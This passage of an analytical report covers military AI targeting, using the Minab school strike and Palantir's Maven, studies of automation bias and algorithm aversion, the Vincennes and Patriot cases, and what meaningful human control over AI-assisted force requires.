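Those officials also list over-reliance on AI as a cause. It could have made a difference only if staff expected Maven to catch stale entries and would otherwise have checked the entries themselves. The officials say staff did expect this, but there is no public evidence about whether they would otherwise have checked. People in a hurry might have skipped the same check with a paper list.

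A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. Palantir has a commercial interest in this answer, but two people familiar with its contracts supported part of it, saying that the government retains primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. In the terms Jacovi and colleagues use for trust in AI, Centcom's staff trusted Maven to uphold an implicit contract that its maker did not accept. Palantir also employs former senior military officials at Centcom's headquarters to keep its software running. It is unknown whether any of them noticed the misunderstanding, but the answer affects how far the contract's wording should excuse the company.

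These accounts disagree more about blame than about facts. It is possible that an institution left a record uncorrected for years, that its staff trusted software to find such records, and that the supplier had no duty to look for them. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

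A few days after the strike, Al Jazeera's *Iran girls' school targeting likely 'deliberate'* (2026) suggested that the school was likely hit on purpose. The missiles probably went where their users sent them, but later evidence that the site had been wrongly classified explains how a precise weapon could hit a school without anyone intending it.

The Minab strike is good evidence that a false record can pass every review in a process that keeps humans in charge, but poor evidence of how often this happens. The military attacked more than 1,000 targets that day, and no public audit shows how many of the other records were wrong. A single strike also cannot show whether Maven makes such mistakes more or less common, because there is no comparable campaign without Maven.

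### Changes since the strike

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. This shows that an automated check was feasible, but not that Palantir had been obliged to give the military one earlier. Outsiders can't tell how much protection the functions give without knowing how many bad records they miss.

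A search limited to the records Maven already takes in would still miss a note in an unconnected tool. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps, which would have had a better chance of catching the error at Minab. After the June report, the Pentagon moved further towards automation with an initiative on agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

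Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that his command was working to protect civilians better. In October, Centcom held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and foreign allies. NPR had reported in March that military commands were paying out of their own budgets for analysts to do work that the Pentagon had once planned centrally.

The Pentagon has not released the findings, which could settle many of the open questions. Lawmakers say that a general from outside Centcom submitted a first version of the report in April and that Centcom has held it since, according to a CNN article in Egypt Independent. On 13 July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report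 at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. That deadline would have little effect as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, as it did in October.

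## How people use and misuse machine advice

Some of the Centcom staff who prepared the first day's targets in Iran reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. If they skipped a check because no flag appeared, they made an *error of omission*, a failure to act because a machine raised no alert. An *error of commission* is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a crane that the software has labelled a launcher. Both can come from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output more than its performance warrants. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. It might lead an officer to dismiss a correct warning that a building on the target list is now a school.

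### Why people follow machines too far, or not far enough

Accepting a machine's answer saves people the effort of checking it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, draw on earlier psychological research describing how people let a machine's output replace their own search for information. People rely on the output more when the task is hard, time is short or they doubt their own ability. Some blame themselves for the machine's mistakes and keep relying on it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that people generally over-trust machines in stressful situations.

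Aversion often starts with a visible mistake. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes how people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake go back to human judgement, even if the algorithm does better on average. An analyst who has seen the software label a haystack as a launcher may ignore its next ten labels, even if nine are right. Aversion also attracts less criticism, since people tend to judge harmful inaction more leniently than harmful action. Kahn and colleagues think this is one reason automation bias gets most of the attention.

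Following advice is not a mistake in itself, and neither is rejecting it. Suppose an analyst and a program each say whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, and they disagree. Let *a* be the analyst's accuracy and *b* the program's, and assume that their mistakes are unrelated. The probability that the analyst is the one who is right is:

*a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]

When an analyst and a program disagree on a yes-or-no question, the analyst is more likely to be right only if the analyst is more accurate than the program. An analyst who is right 72 per cent of the time should give way to a program that is right 90 per cent of the time, because when they disagree, the analyst has only a 22 per cent chance of being right, assuming their errors are independent. If the program is guessing, the analyst's chance stays at 72 per cent and giving way is a mistake. So nobody can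 tell whether a person who changes an answer is biased without knowing how accurate the person and the adviser are.

### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents used a short list of identifying features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with some features hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds.

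In most of the real rounds, respondents gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still going through that process. Horowitz and Kahn assigned all of this at random, along with whether the advice was right.

The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to be overconfident in it, and people who knew a lot to use it sensibly. The results roughly matched this pattern. Respondents with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25 per cent for people with a middling background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Few respondents were at the high end, since only 25 of some 9,000 got both questions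 about AI fully right.

Other factors also had modest effects on how often people switched their answers. With an AI adviser, people switched 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds and 1.7 points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested. They switched about one point less often for each extra correct answer they had given in practice. People switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an AI than for a human.

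These figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they show how readily people switched but not how often the advice misled them. The average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing between two answers. People who can barely do a task have good reason to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested. The curve is therefore decent evidence that experience with AI is related to willingness to take its advice, but weaker evidence that people in the middle of the curve rely on it too much.

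### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues ran the same task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or younger. This time they counted how often people followed wrong advice, only in the easier rounds, where a careful respondent could work out the answer from the picture.

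| | Cadets | Public | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% (20 trials) | 9.0% (143 trials) | All easier trials with an AI adviser: 516 for cadets, 1,592 for the public |
| Kept the first answer when the AI was right | 44.4% (229 trials) | 45.1% (718 trials) | The same 516 and 1,592 trials |
| Adjusted probability of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% | 870 trials with wrong AI advice, both groups together |
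| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% | Five practice rounds per person |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier AI trials, including those in which the advice was right. The adjusted figures are about twice as high, mainly because they come from a statistical model that uses only trials with wrong advice. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

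The comparison may understate the cadets' advantage. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right, and the cadets were probably right more often. If both groups were as accurate in the real rounds as in practice, the cadets gave up a correct answer about one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and the public did so about one time in three.

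The reason for the difference between cadets and civilians is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI may explain it, though they say they cannot prove this. In their model, neither a person's background in AI nor their practice score had a significant effect. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools spread widely in between. All the cadets were at one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets may also have been better at the task or more careful with it.

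The figures for aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues counted a trial as aversion if the AI was right and the person did not switch. They say they looked at advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but the number of trials does not fit this. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, 1,180 in all, and an AI adviser appeared in about 44 per cent of rounds. That gives about 519 trials, and the table lists 516. The total therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice.

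If that is right, we can learn very little about aversion from the 44 and 45 per cent figures. They also cannot support the paper's conclusion that people reject right advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. Even without this problem, people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

One result does suggest good judgement among the cadets. They switched almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent, against 4.6), while the description made little difference to the matched civilians. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right in the experiment, but outside it, it is sensible to consider an adviser's record of testing.

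### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had a robot give people random advice. Participants watched a series of eight grey pictures of places, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its own opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in a random half of the 12 trials. It had told participants beforehand that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

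In the first experiment, 135 people made identifications with a robot that was either in the room or on a screen. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but after a disagreement accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications after a disagreement, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. How human the robot looked or sounded made little difference. Participants reversed 67.9 per cent of the time with the most humanlike version and 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that displayed text.

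Participants never learned which of their answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. On average, those in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to the robot made sense given that belief, but they were wrong to hold the belief without any evidence.

When the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was random and gave them no reason to be surer. In a headquarters, this effect could be harder to spot than a changed decision, because the analyst's decision stays the same and the analyst only becomes less willing to check it again.

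Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task, which tested memory for symbols in people with no relevant expertise, bears no resemblance to real military identification. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study closer to military practice. In it, 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. The options ranged from saving every civilian, with six million deaths in total, to saving every soldier, with four million.

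After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. Sixteen returned to their original answer. The cadets seem to have treated the robot much as they would a person, though a fair-sized difference could go undetected in groups this small. No group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked to reconsider.

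### What people say about trust

Attitude surveys record what people say they would accept, which may not match what they do in experiments on advice. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a *conjoint experiment*, in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions if it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise and left humans some control. International oversight also increased their trust.

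Lushenko concludes that his results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results do suggest that senior officers distinguish between systems that deserve trust and those that don't. But the survey gave officers a list of a system's features, which users of a real system may not have. It also did not test whether they would notice a wrong recommendation from a system they had approved of.

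People may also back a technology they don't trust. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, asked 1,008 American adults about AI in armed drones, police surveillance, surgery, cars and content moderation. Support for using AI exceeded trust in it by about five points on a 100-point scale, and by 5.4 points for armed drones. The gap was small but appeared in every field.

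Kreps and colleagues suggest several reasons why people may support using AI more than they trust it, including fear of missing out, hope that later versions will be better, and a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks. However, they tested these reasons mainly on content moderation, so they have not shown that the same reasons explain support for armed drones. The gap still matters to armed forces, because wide use of a system is poor evidence that its users trust it. They may use it because everyone else does, or because they have no other way to get through the work.

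### Why a better system can have harder errors

Automation bias may increase as software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A person who rarely finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking for one. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to recognise. A better model no longer mistakes buses for launchers, which any analyst would catch, but it may still mistake a lorry carrying a long pipe for a launcher.

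Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and analysts catch 60 of the errors, so 40 get through. An improved version makes only 50 errors, but the analysts have grown used to approving its recommendations and catch only five. Now 45 errors get through, five more than before. If the program made only ten errors, fewer would get through even if the analysts caught none. Greater accuracy is still worth having, but less careful checking can cancel out a modest improvement.

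As a system becomes more accurate, it becomes harder to tell whether analysts are checking its recommendations at all. If 99 per cent of the recommendations are right, an analyst who approves every one without looking will be right 99 per cent of the time. A supervisor could find out by inserting some recommendations known to be wrong and seeing who rejects them.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

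On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

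The official American investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending and had sent a code associated with Iranian fighters. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data.

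The Vincennes is a doubtful example of algorithm aversion, because the investigation's findings fit a crew that misread the Aegis data better than one that rejected it. If the crew had understood the display and disbelieved it, more trust in Aegis might have saved the airliner. But if they misread it, they may have thought they were following the machine, and would have needed a clearer display or someone to read the altitude again.

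In 2003, the Patriot missile system was wrong about two allied aircraft, and its operators did not stop it from shooting them down. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, credited Patriot with eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. The two allied aircraft made up 18 per cent of the engagements, which led an army general to ask the U.S. Army Research Laboratory to study the human side separately. In a third incident, a Patriot battery wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

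According to MIT Technology Review, the Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic". SpaceNews reported that the Board wanted the troops to have a greater role in choosing targets. The Board also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from Patriot's radar and other sensors. An operator who doubted the system would therefore have had less information to check it against.

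The army's own briefing pointed to training as a cause. Officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had weakened, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The identification problem was not new, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Board as "puzzled" that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

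The operators followed the machine too far, which is automation bias by definition, but their protocol and training required them to, so it would be unfair to attribute all of this to their psychology. Kahn and colleagues similarly place the fault with decisions made higher up when standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Warning the operators about bias would have done little while the protocol stayed the same.

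### How far the experiments apply to combat

The Vincennes and Patriot cases were quite different from the laboratory tasks. In the experiments, one person answers alone, loses nothing by being wrong and can always see that there is a choice to make. On the Vincennes, the captain depended on what others in a crowded control room told him about the data. The Patriot operators had to interrupt a process that would otherwise continue. None of the experiments on identifying targets tested what happens when a machine gives no warning, so they provide no evidence about errors of omission like the one that may have occurred before the strike on Minab.

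The advice in these experiments was also wrong far more often than a useful military system's should be. Holbrook's robot was no better than chance, and Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether their advisers were right. Researchers include frequent errors so that they have enough to study. But if people relax as errors become rare, short experiments with frequent errors will not show this, and a participant who does ten or 12 trials has no time to become complacent.

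Results may also depend on who takes part. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair substitute for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to do the identification task differently. The later study with West Point cadets, which they co-wrote, found a difference of more than two to one. Cadets may also be a poor guide to sergeants with ten years' experience, who could be more alert to a system's faults or more used to accepting its answers. Real stakes could lead people to check more carefully, or to follow the machine because an officer who wrongly overrides it will have to explain why.

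### Warnings, explanations and training

A general warning that a machine can be wrong seems to have little effect. Holbrook's robot told people it was fallible, and most still deferred to it. Showing how uncertain the machine is about each case might help more, because analysts could then check the doubtful cases most closely. That works only if the uncertainty scores are well calibrated. None of these experiments tested this approach, because they described the adviser in general terms and gave no probability for each answer.

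Explanations of an AI's output have a mixed record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or demand too much effort, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation can also be convincing but wrong. For example, software that mistakes a crane for a launcher might justify its label with "long barrel, military paint, near a known base". The more successful designs in the review got people to question the output and verify it independently. The software might, for instance, show the analyst an image of the suspected launcher from a second sensor and ask what is in it before revealing its own label.

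Some researchers use the term *cognitive forcing* for measures that make people think before they accept an answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. They suggest making users deliberate before they see the advice, or giving advice only on request. But their own participants, like those of Horowitz and Kahn, had already committed to an answer when the advice came, and most of them abandoned it when the advice contradicted it. Answering first is therefore not enough, at least for people who are unsure of themselves. In Holbrook's first experiment, participants who changed their answer had initially been about 49 per cent confident, compared with about 66 per cent for those who kept theirs.

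Feedback is more promising. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reviews studies in which people typically do a task with a machine's help and learn the right answer after each decision. They come to trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones, which Holbrook's participants had no chance to do. Armed forces can provide such feedback in exercises, where the instructors know what every object is, but in war nobody may ever find out whether the vehicle was a launcher.

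Training can also make matters worse. The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found may mean that a short course moves people from wariness to overconfidence, but this is a guess because they compared different people at one moment rather than following individuals as they learned. There is firmer evidence from the Patriot operators, whose years of training had taught them to trust the system and let other skills fade. CSET describes a more useful approach from Squad X, an American programme that paired infantry with robotic vehicles. Its trials suggested including the AI when planning and rehearsing missions, so that soldiers could work out how far to trust it before they depended on it.

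Soldiers also need practice without the machine. In one of the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI made just as many of its mistakes after the researchers took it away. They had apparently learned its way of classifying the examples and even applied it to evenly balanced ones. An analyst who has learned to recognise launchers from a program's labels may make the same errors as the program, such as mistaking a lorry for a launcher, and so be unable to correct them.

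## What human control requires

An officer's approval of a machine's recommendation affects the outcome only if the officer would have refused a bad one. Otherwise, the approval only adds the officer's name to a strike that would have happened anyway. *Meaningful human control*, the usual term for a stricter standard than approval alone, requires that the people in control have the information, time, competence and authority to shape or stop a use of force.

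Official assurances are often about the weaker standard. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Both claims could be true even if an officer approved every target without reading about any of them.

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the erosion of meaningful human control among the concerns. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, quoted in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said the person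 who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

### What an approver needs

The commission opened the hearing with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq. In 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding.

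Ellison could see the man, had a moment to think, could recognise panic, and had soldiers who obeyed him. Software that looked for weapons would have correctly identified the machine gun, but someone approving its label on a distant screen might never have seen the man's face. The case shows that an approver would need the advantages Ellison had to do better than the label. It doesn't show that soldiers usually judge faces well, since some of them misread panic as aggression.

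Human control first requires information that is independent of the machine. If an officer checks the label "launcher" against the same blurred image that the software used, they may well make the same mistake. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a bill that went before the U.S. Congress in July, would partly address this problem. For five years, it would require anyone using an autonomous or AI-enabled system to apply force to verify the target with a source that AI had not exclusively generated. But a planner could have met that requirement by looking up the Minab school in the military's target database, because people maintain the database largely by hand. The planner would have found the same wrong entry that Maven had used. A stricter rule would require a source that does not rely on the machine's data, whether or not AI helped to produce that source.

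Approvers also need time to use the information. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, notes that time pressure and complexity may make oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful". Mysyshyn told the hearing that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. This does little harm if people had spent those hours copying data between systems, but it could be dangerous if they had used the time to call a colleague and check who lived in a building.

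Competence requires understanding the AI system as well as the target. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, testified that a small change in the input to a statistical AI system can produce a very different output. An officer who didn't know this might see the software label one lorry correctly and assume it would do the same for a nearly identical one. Chapa wanted specialised training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that they need to be taught the pitfalls of approving a machine's suggestions, because human approval stops working as a safeguard once the approver treats those suggestions as unchallengeable.

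An approver who knows enough to refuse may still lack the authority. Suppose an officer can approve a target with one click but must explain any refusal in writing to a general who wants a full list by morning. The officer has a formal right to refuse, but the procedure discourages it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes building this authority into the software, so that staff can reject an output without disrupting everything that depends on it. Unclear or very serious cases would go automatically to a higher level of review. Escalation helps only if the senior officer has more time or better information than the junior one.

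Finally, someone must be able to stop the attack after approving it. With a ranked list, this is easy until the order goes out. Stopping an autonomous weapon requires a working link and a display that shows what the weapon is about to hit. If a drone reaches its target 20 seconds after selecting it, and the operator needs 15 seconds to notice a mistake and another 10 to send the command, the command arrives five seconds too late. Mysyshyn wanted testers to check whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure.

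### Two illustrative sums

Suppose a headquarters has to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One approver working without a break would have about 86 seconds per target. Ten approvers on duty at all times would have about 14 minutes per target, but this would take 20 people working 12-hour shifts. To spend an hour on each target, the headquarters would need about 42 approvers on duty at once.

These numbers are illustrative. Planners can also start reviewing a list before a war begins, and three extra days would give the same ten approvers another 43 minutes per target. Some targets need much less time than others. However, staff can't safely use recorded confidence levels to decide which ones to check quickly, because confidence in the Minab site's classification reportedly stayed high throughout.

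The second sum concerns what the checks achieve. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *k* the share of its recommendations that a person checks, and *d* the share of errors that a check catches. Then:

Share of wrong recommendations that get through = *e*(1 − *kd*)

Suppose the machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and a person who checks a case misses a tenth of the errors. For 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, the results would be:

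| Illustrative case | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person checks every case | 90 | 10 | 1% |
| The person checks a fifth of the cases, chosen at random | 18 | 82 | 8.2% |
| The person checks every case, but 60 errors come from a record that both the person and the machine use | 36 | 64 | 6.4% |
| The person checks every case, but all the errors come from a shared record | 0 | 100 | 10% |

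If a proper check takes about seven minutes, a single approver can check only about 200 of the 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which is the case where 82 errors get through. The approver could do better by checking the 200 most doubtful targets. If those contained half of the errors, the approver would catch 45 errors and 55 would get through.

By these calculations, better information may also help more than extra staff. In the third case, a person checks all 1,000 targets and catches 36 errors. Someone who checked only 500, chosen at random, but had an independent source for each would catch 45. Neither calculation includes the correct targets that a checker wrongly rejects. Those mistakes also do harm, and may matter a great deal to troops under attack.

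### Tracking and tracing

A human approver controls one decision at a time. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out what it would take for people to control a whole system, including the parts that run without them. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. The paper treats a weapon and its software as part of the process through which people act, and adapts both requirements to it.

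They call the first condition *tracking*. A system meets it if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a commander wants to avoid attacking anywhere near children. The system would have to detect whether children were at the target and hold back if they were. A system that detected the children and attacked anyway would respond to the facts but not to the commander's reasons.

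Tracking also covers how the system would behave in conditions it has not yet operated in. The model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow behind them fails this requirement, even if it classifies every test picture correctly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't demand perfection, so someone still has to decide how reliable the system must be.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that people may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. This understanding can come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the time of an accident, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander who can't recall an autonomous weapon may still have controlled its use if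 they understood the weapon when they decided to launch it.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its moral consequences. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody intends harm, and between them they know everything they need to, but no one meets the condition. Something like this may have happened before the Minab strike, when some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence and Palantir's contracts made the government responsible for the data. It is not public whether anyone in either organisation understood both the software's limits and what the staff expected of it.

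One weakness of the account is that tracking depends on which reasons are relevant, and whose. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack and it does what the commander wants, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the attack is under meaningful human control. They accept this because they consider control necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use. Two witnesses at the September hearing made similar points. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that if commanders decide to accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within that decision. Mysyshyn said that AI would not correct a human assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target.

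Even so, the two conditions can reveal failures that the phrase "human in the loop" hides. An investigator who applied them would have to find out who pressed the button, and also what the system responded to and what the people around it understood.

### Deciding before launch or at the moment of firing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast two views of human control. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy a weapon, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control something from a distance in time and space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand the weapon. They cite a list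 by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using one, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with it.

Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) gives an example of control exercised in advance. A commander sends an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour in a defined area. The commander sets the boundaries, the target characteristics, the confidence threshold and the procedure for aborting, and the system records everything it does. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the term "control" with "command", partly because a chain of decisions comes before a weapon's deployment.

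People who decide in advance can be rested, consult lawyers and compare several sources. Planners could have found the mistake at Minab with an internet search days before the war, while someone asked to confirm the launch in the last few seconds probably could not. But people who decide in advance also have to predict what will be at the target when the weapon strikes. In Somalia, Colonel Campbell found children playing in three abandoned tanks. The tanks would have matched the example in Small Wars Journal, since they were enemy armoured vehicles where he expected them to be, and he learned about the children only because he waited and looked.

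Limits on place, time and target type make the forecast easier. If there is a 2 per cent chance each hour that a civilian vehicle will enter an area, the chance rises to about 38 per cent over a 24-hour mission (1 − 0.98^24). These figures are also illustrative, and real traffic will vary with the hour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can also improve control by changing the surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists might be acceptable in a lane closed to them. An army has much less power over who enters a battlefield, so the nearest equivalent is to use the weapon only where civilians are very unlikely to be, such as parts of the open sea.

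Careful planning is therefore the better protection against a false record, while a last look is better for catching what has changed since the plan was made. Where civilians may be present, an army that gives up either check needs another way to catch the same mistakes.

### The argument from speed and jamming

The Small Wars Journal article is also a good statement of the case against always requiring a late approval. Eric Wesley, a retired general who was deputy commander of the US Army's Futures Command, wrote it with Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company and so may have a commercial interest in the question. They describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm what a machine has already found. They write that the click may become a "ritual". Mysyshyn made a similar point about the approval button, but Wesley and Poynton conclude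 that the most humane decision may sometimes come well before the final second. They accept that a final approval will be essential in other cases.

They also argue that the person may be the weaker judge. John Murray, a retired general, recalled that the army could consider a young tank gunner ready for battle if he identified 80 per cent of the vehicles on flash cards. Experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks. If both figures held in the field and the gunner's mistakes were unrelated to the algorithm's, a gunner who disagreed with the algorithm on whether a vehicle was friendly or hostile would be right only about 5 per cent of the time, and an army that let him overrule it would lose more friendly vehicles.

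But 80 per cent is a pass mark, not a measure of gunners' actual performance, and neither figure comes from combat. The comparison also assumes that the gunner and the machine have the same evidence. An approver who has heard on the radio that a friendly platoon is crossing the field may be right to overrule a machine that is much better at recognising vehicles. This is another reason to give approvers independent information, because without it, an approver who is worse at the task than the machine adds very little except delay.

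Missile defence is the clearest case for acting without human approval, because an incoming missile may leave no time for it. The bill in Congress exempts American missile-defence systems, and Wesley and Poynton argue that anyone who accepts this exemption has accepted that the need for approval depends on the mission. That seems right, but it leaves open how far the exception should extend. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that developers now propose to use trained AI models well beyond air defence, including in ground operations and cities. It is hard to predict how such models will behave in conditions unlike those they were trained in. There are also far more things a model can mistake for a target in a city than along the path of a ballistic missile.

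The exemption may be too wide even in air defence. The bill appears to exempt a missile-defence system whatever it fires at, so its rules might not apply to a Patriot battery that fired on a crewed aircraft, as Patriots did on friendly aircraft in 2003. The bill could have limited the exemption to firing at incoming missiles and other munitions.

Jamming also makes human control difficult, because an operator can't approve an attack over a link that the enemy has cut. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when this happens. But if the pilot chooses the target before the link fails, as pilots of last-mile drones already do, the software only has to follow it. This works less well if the jamming extends so far from the front that pilots lose their drones before they can see any targets. Commanders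 would then have to give up those attacks or rely on limits set before launch. Relying on such limits is easier to justify when the targets are armoured vehicles in empty fields than when they are people in a town.

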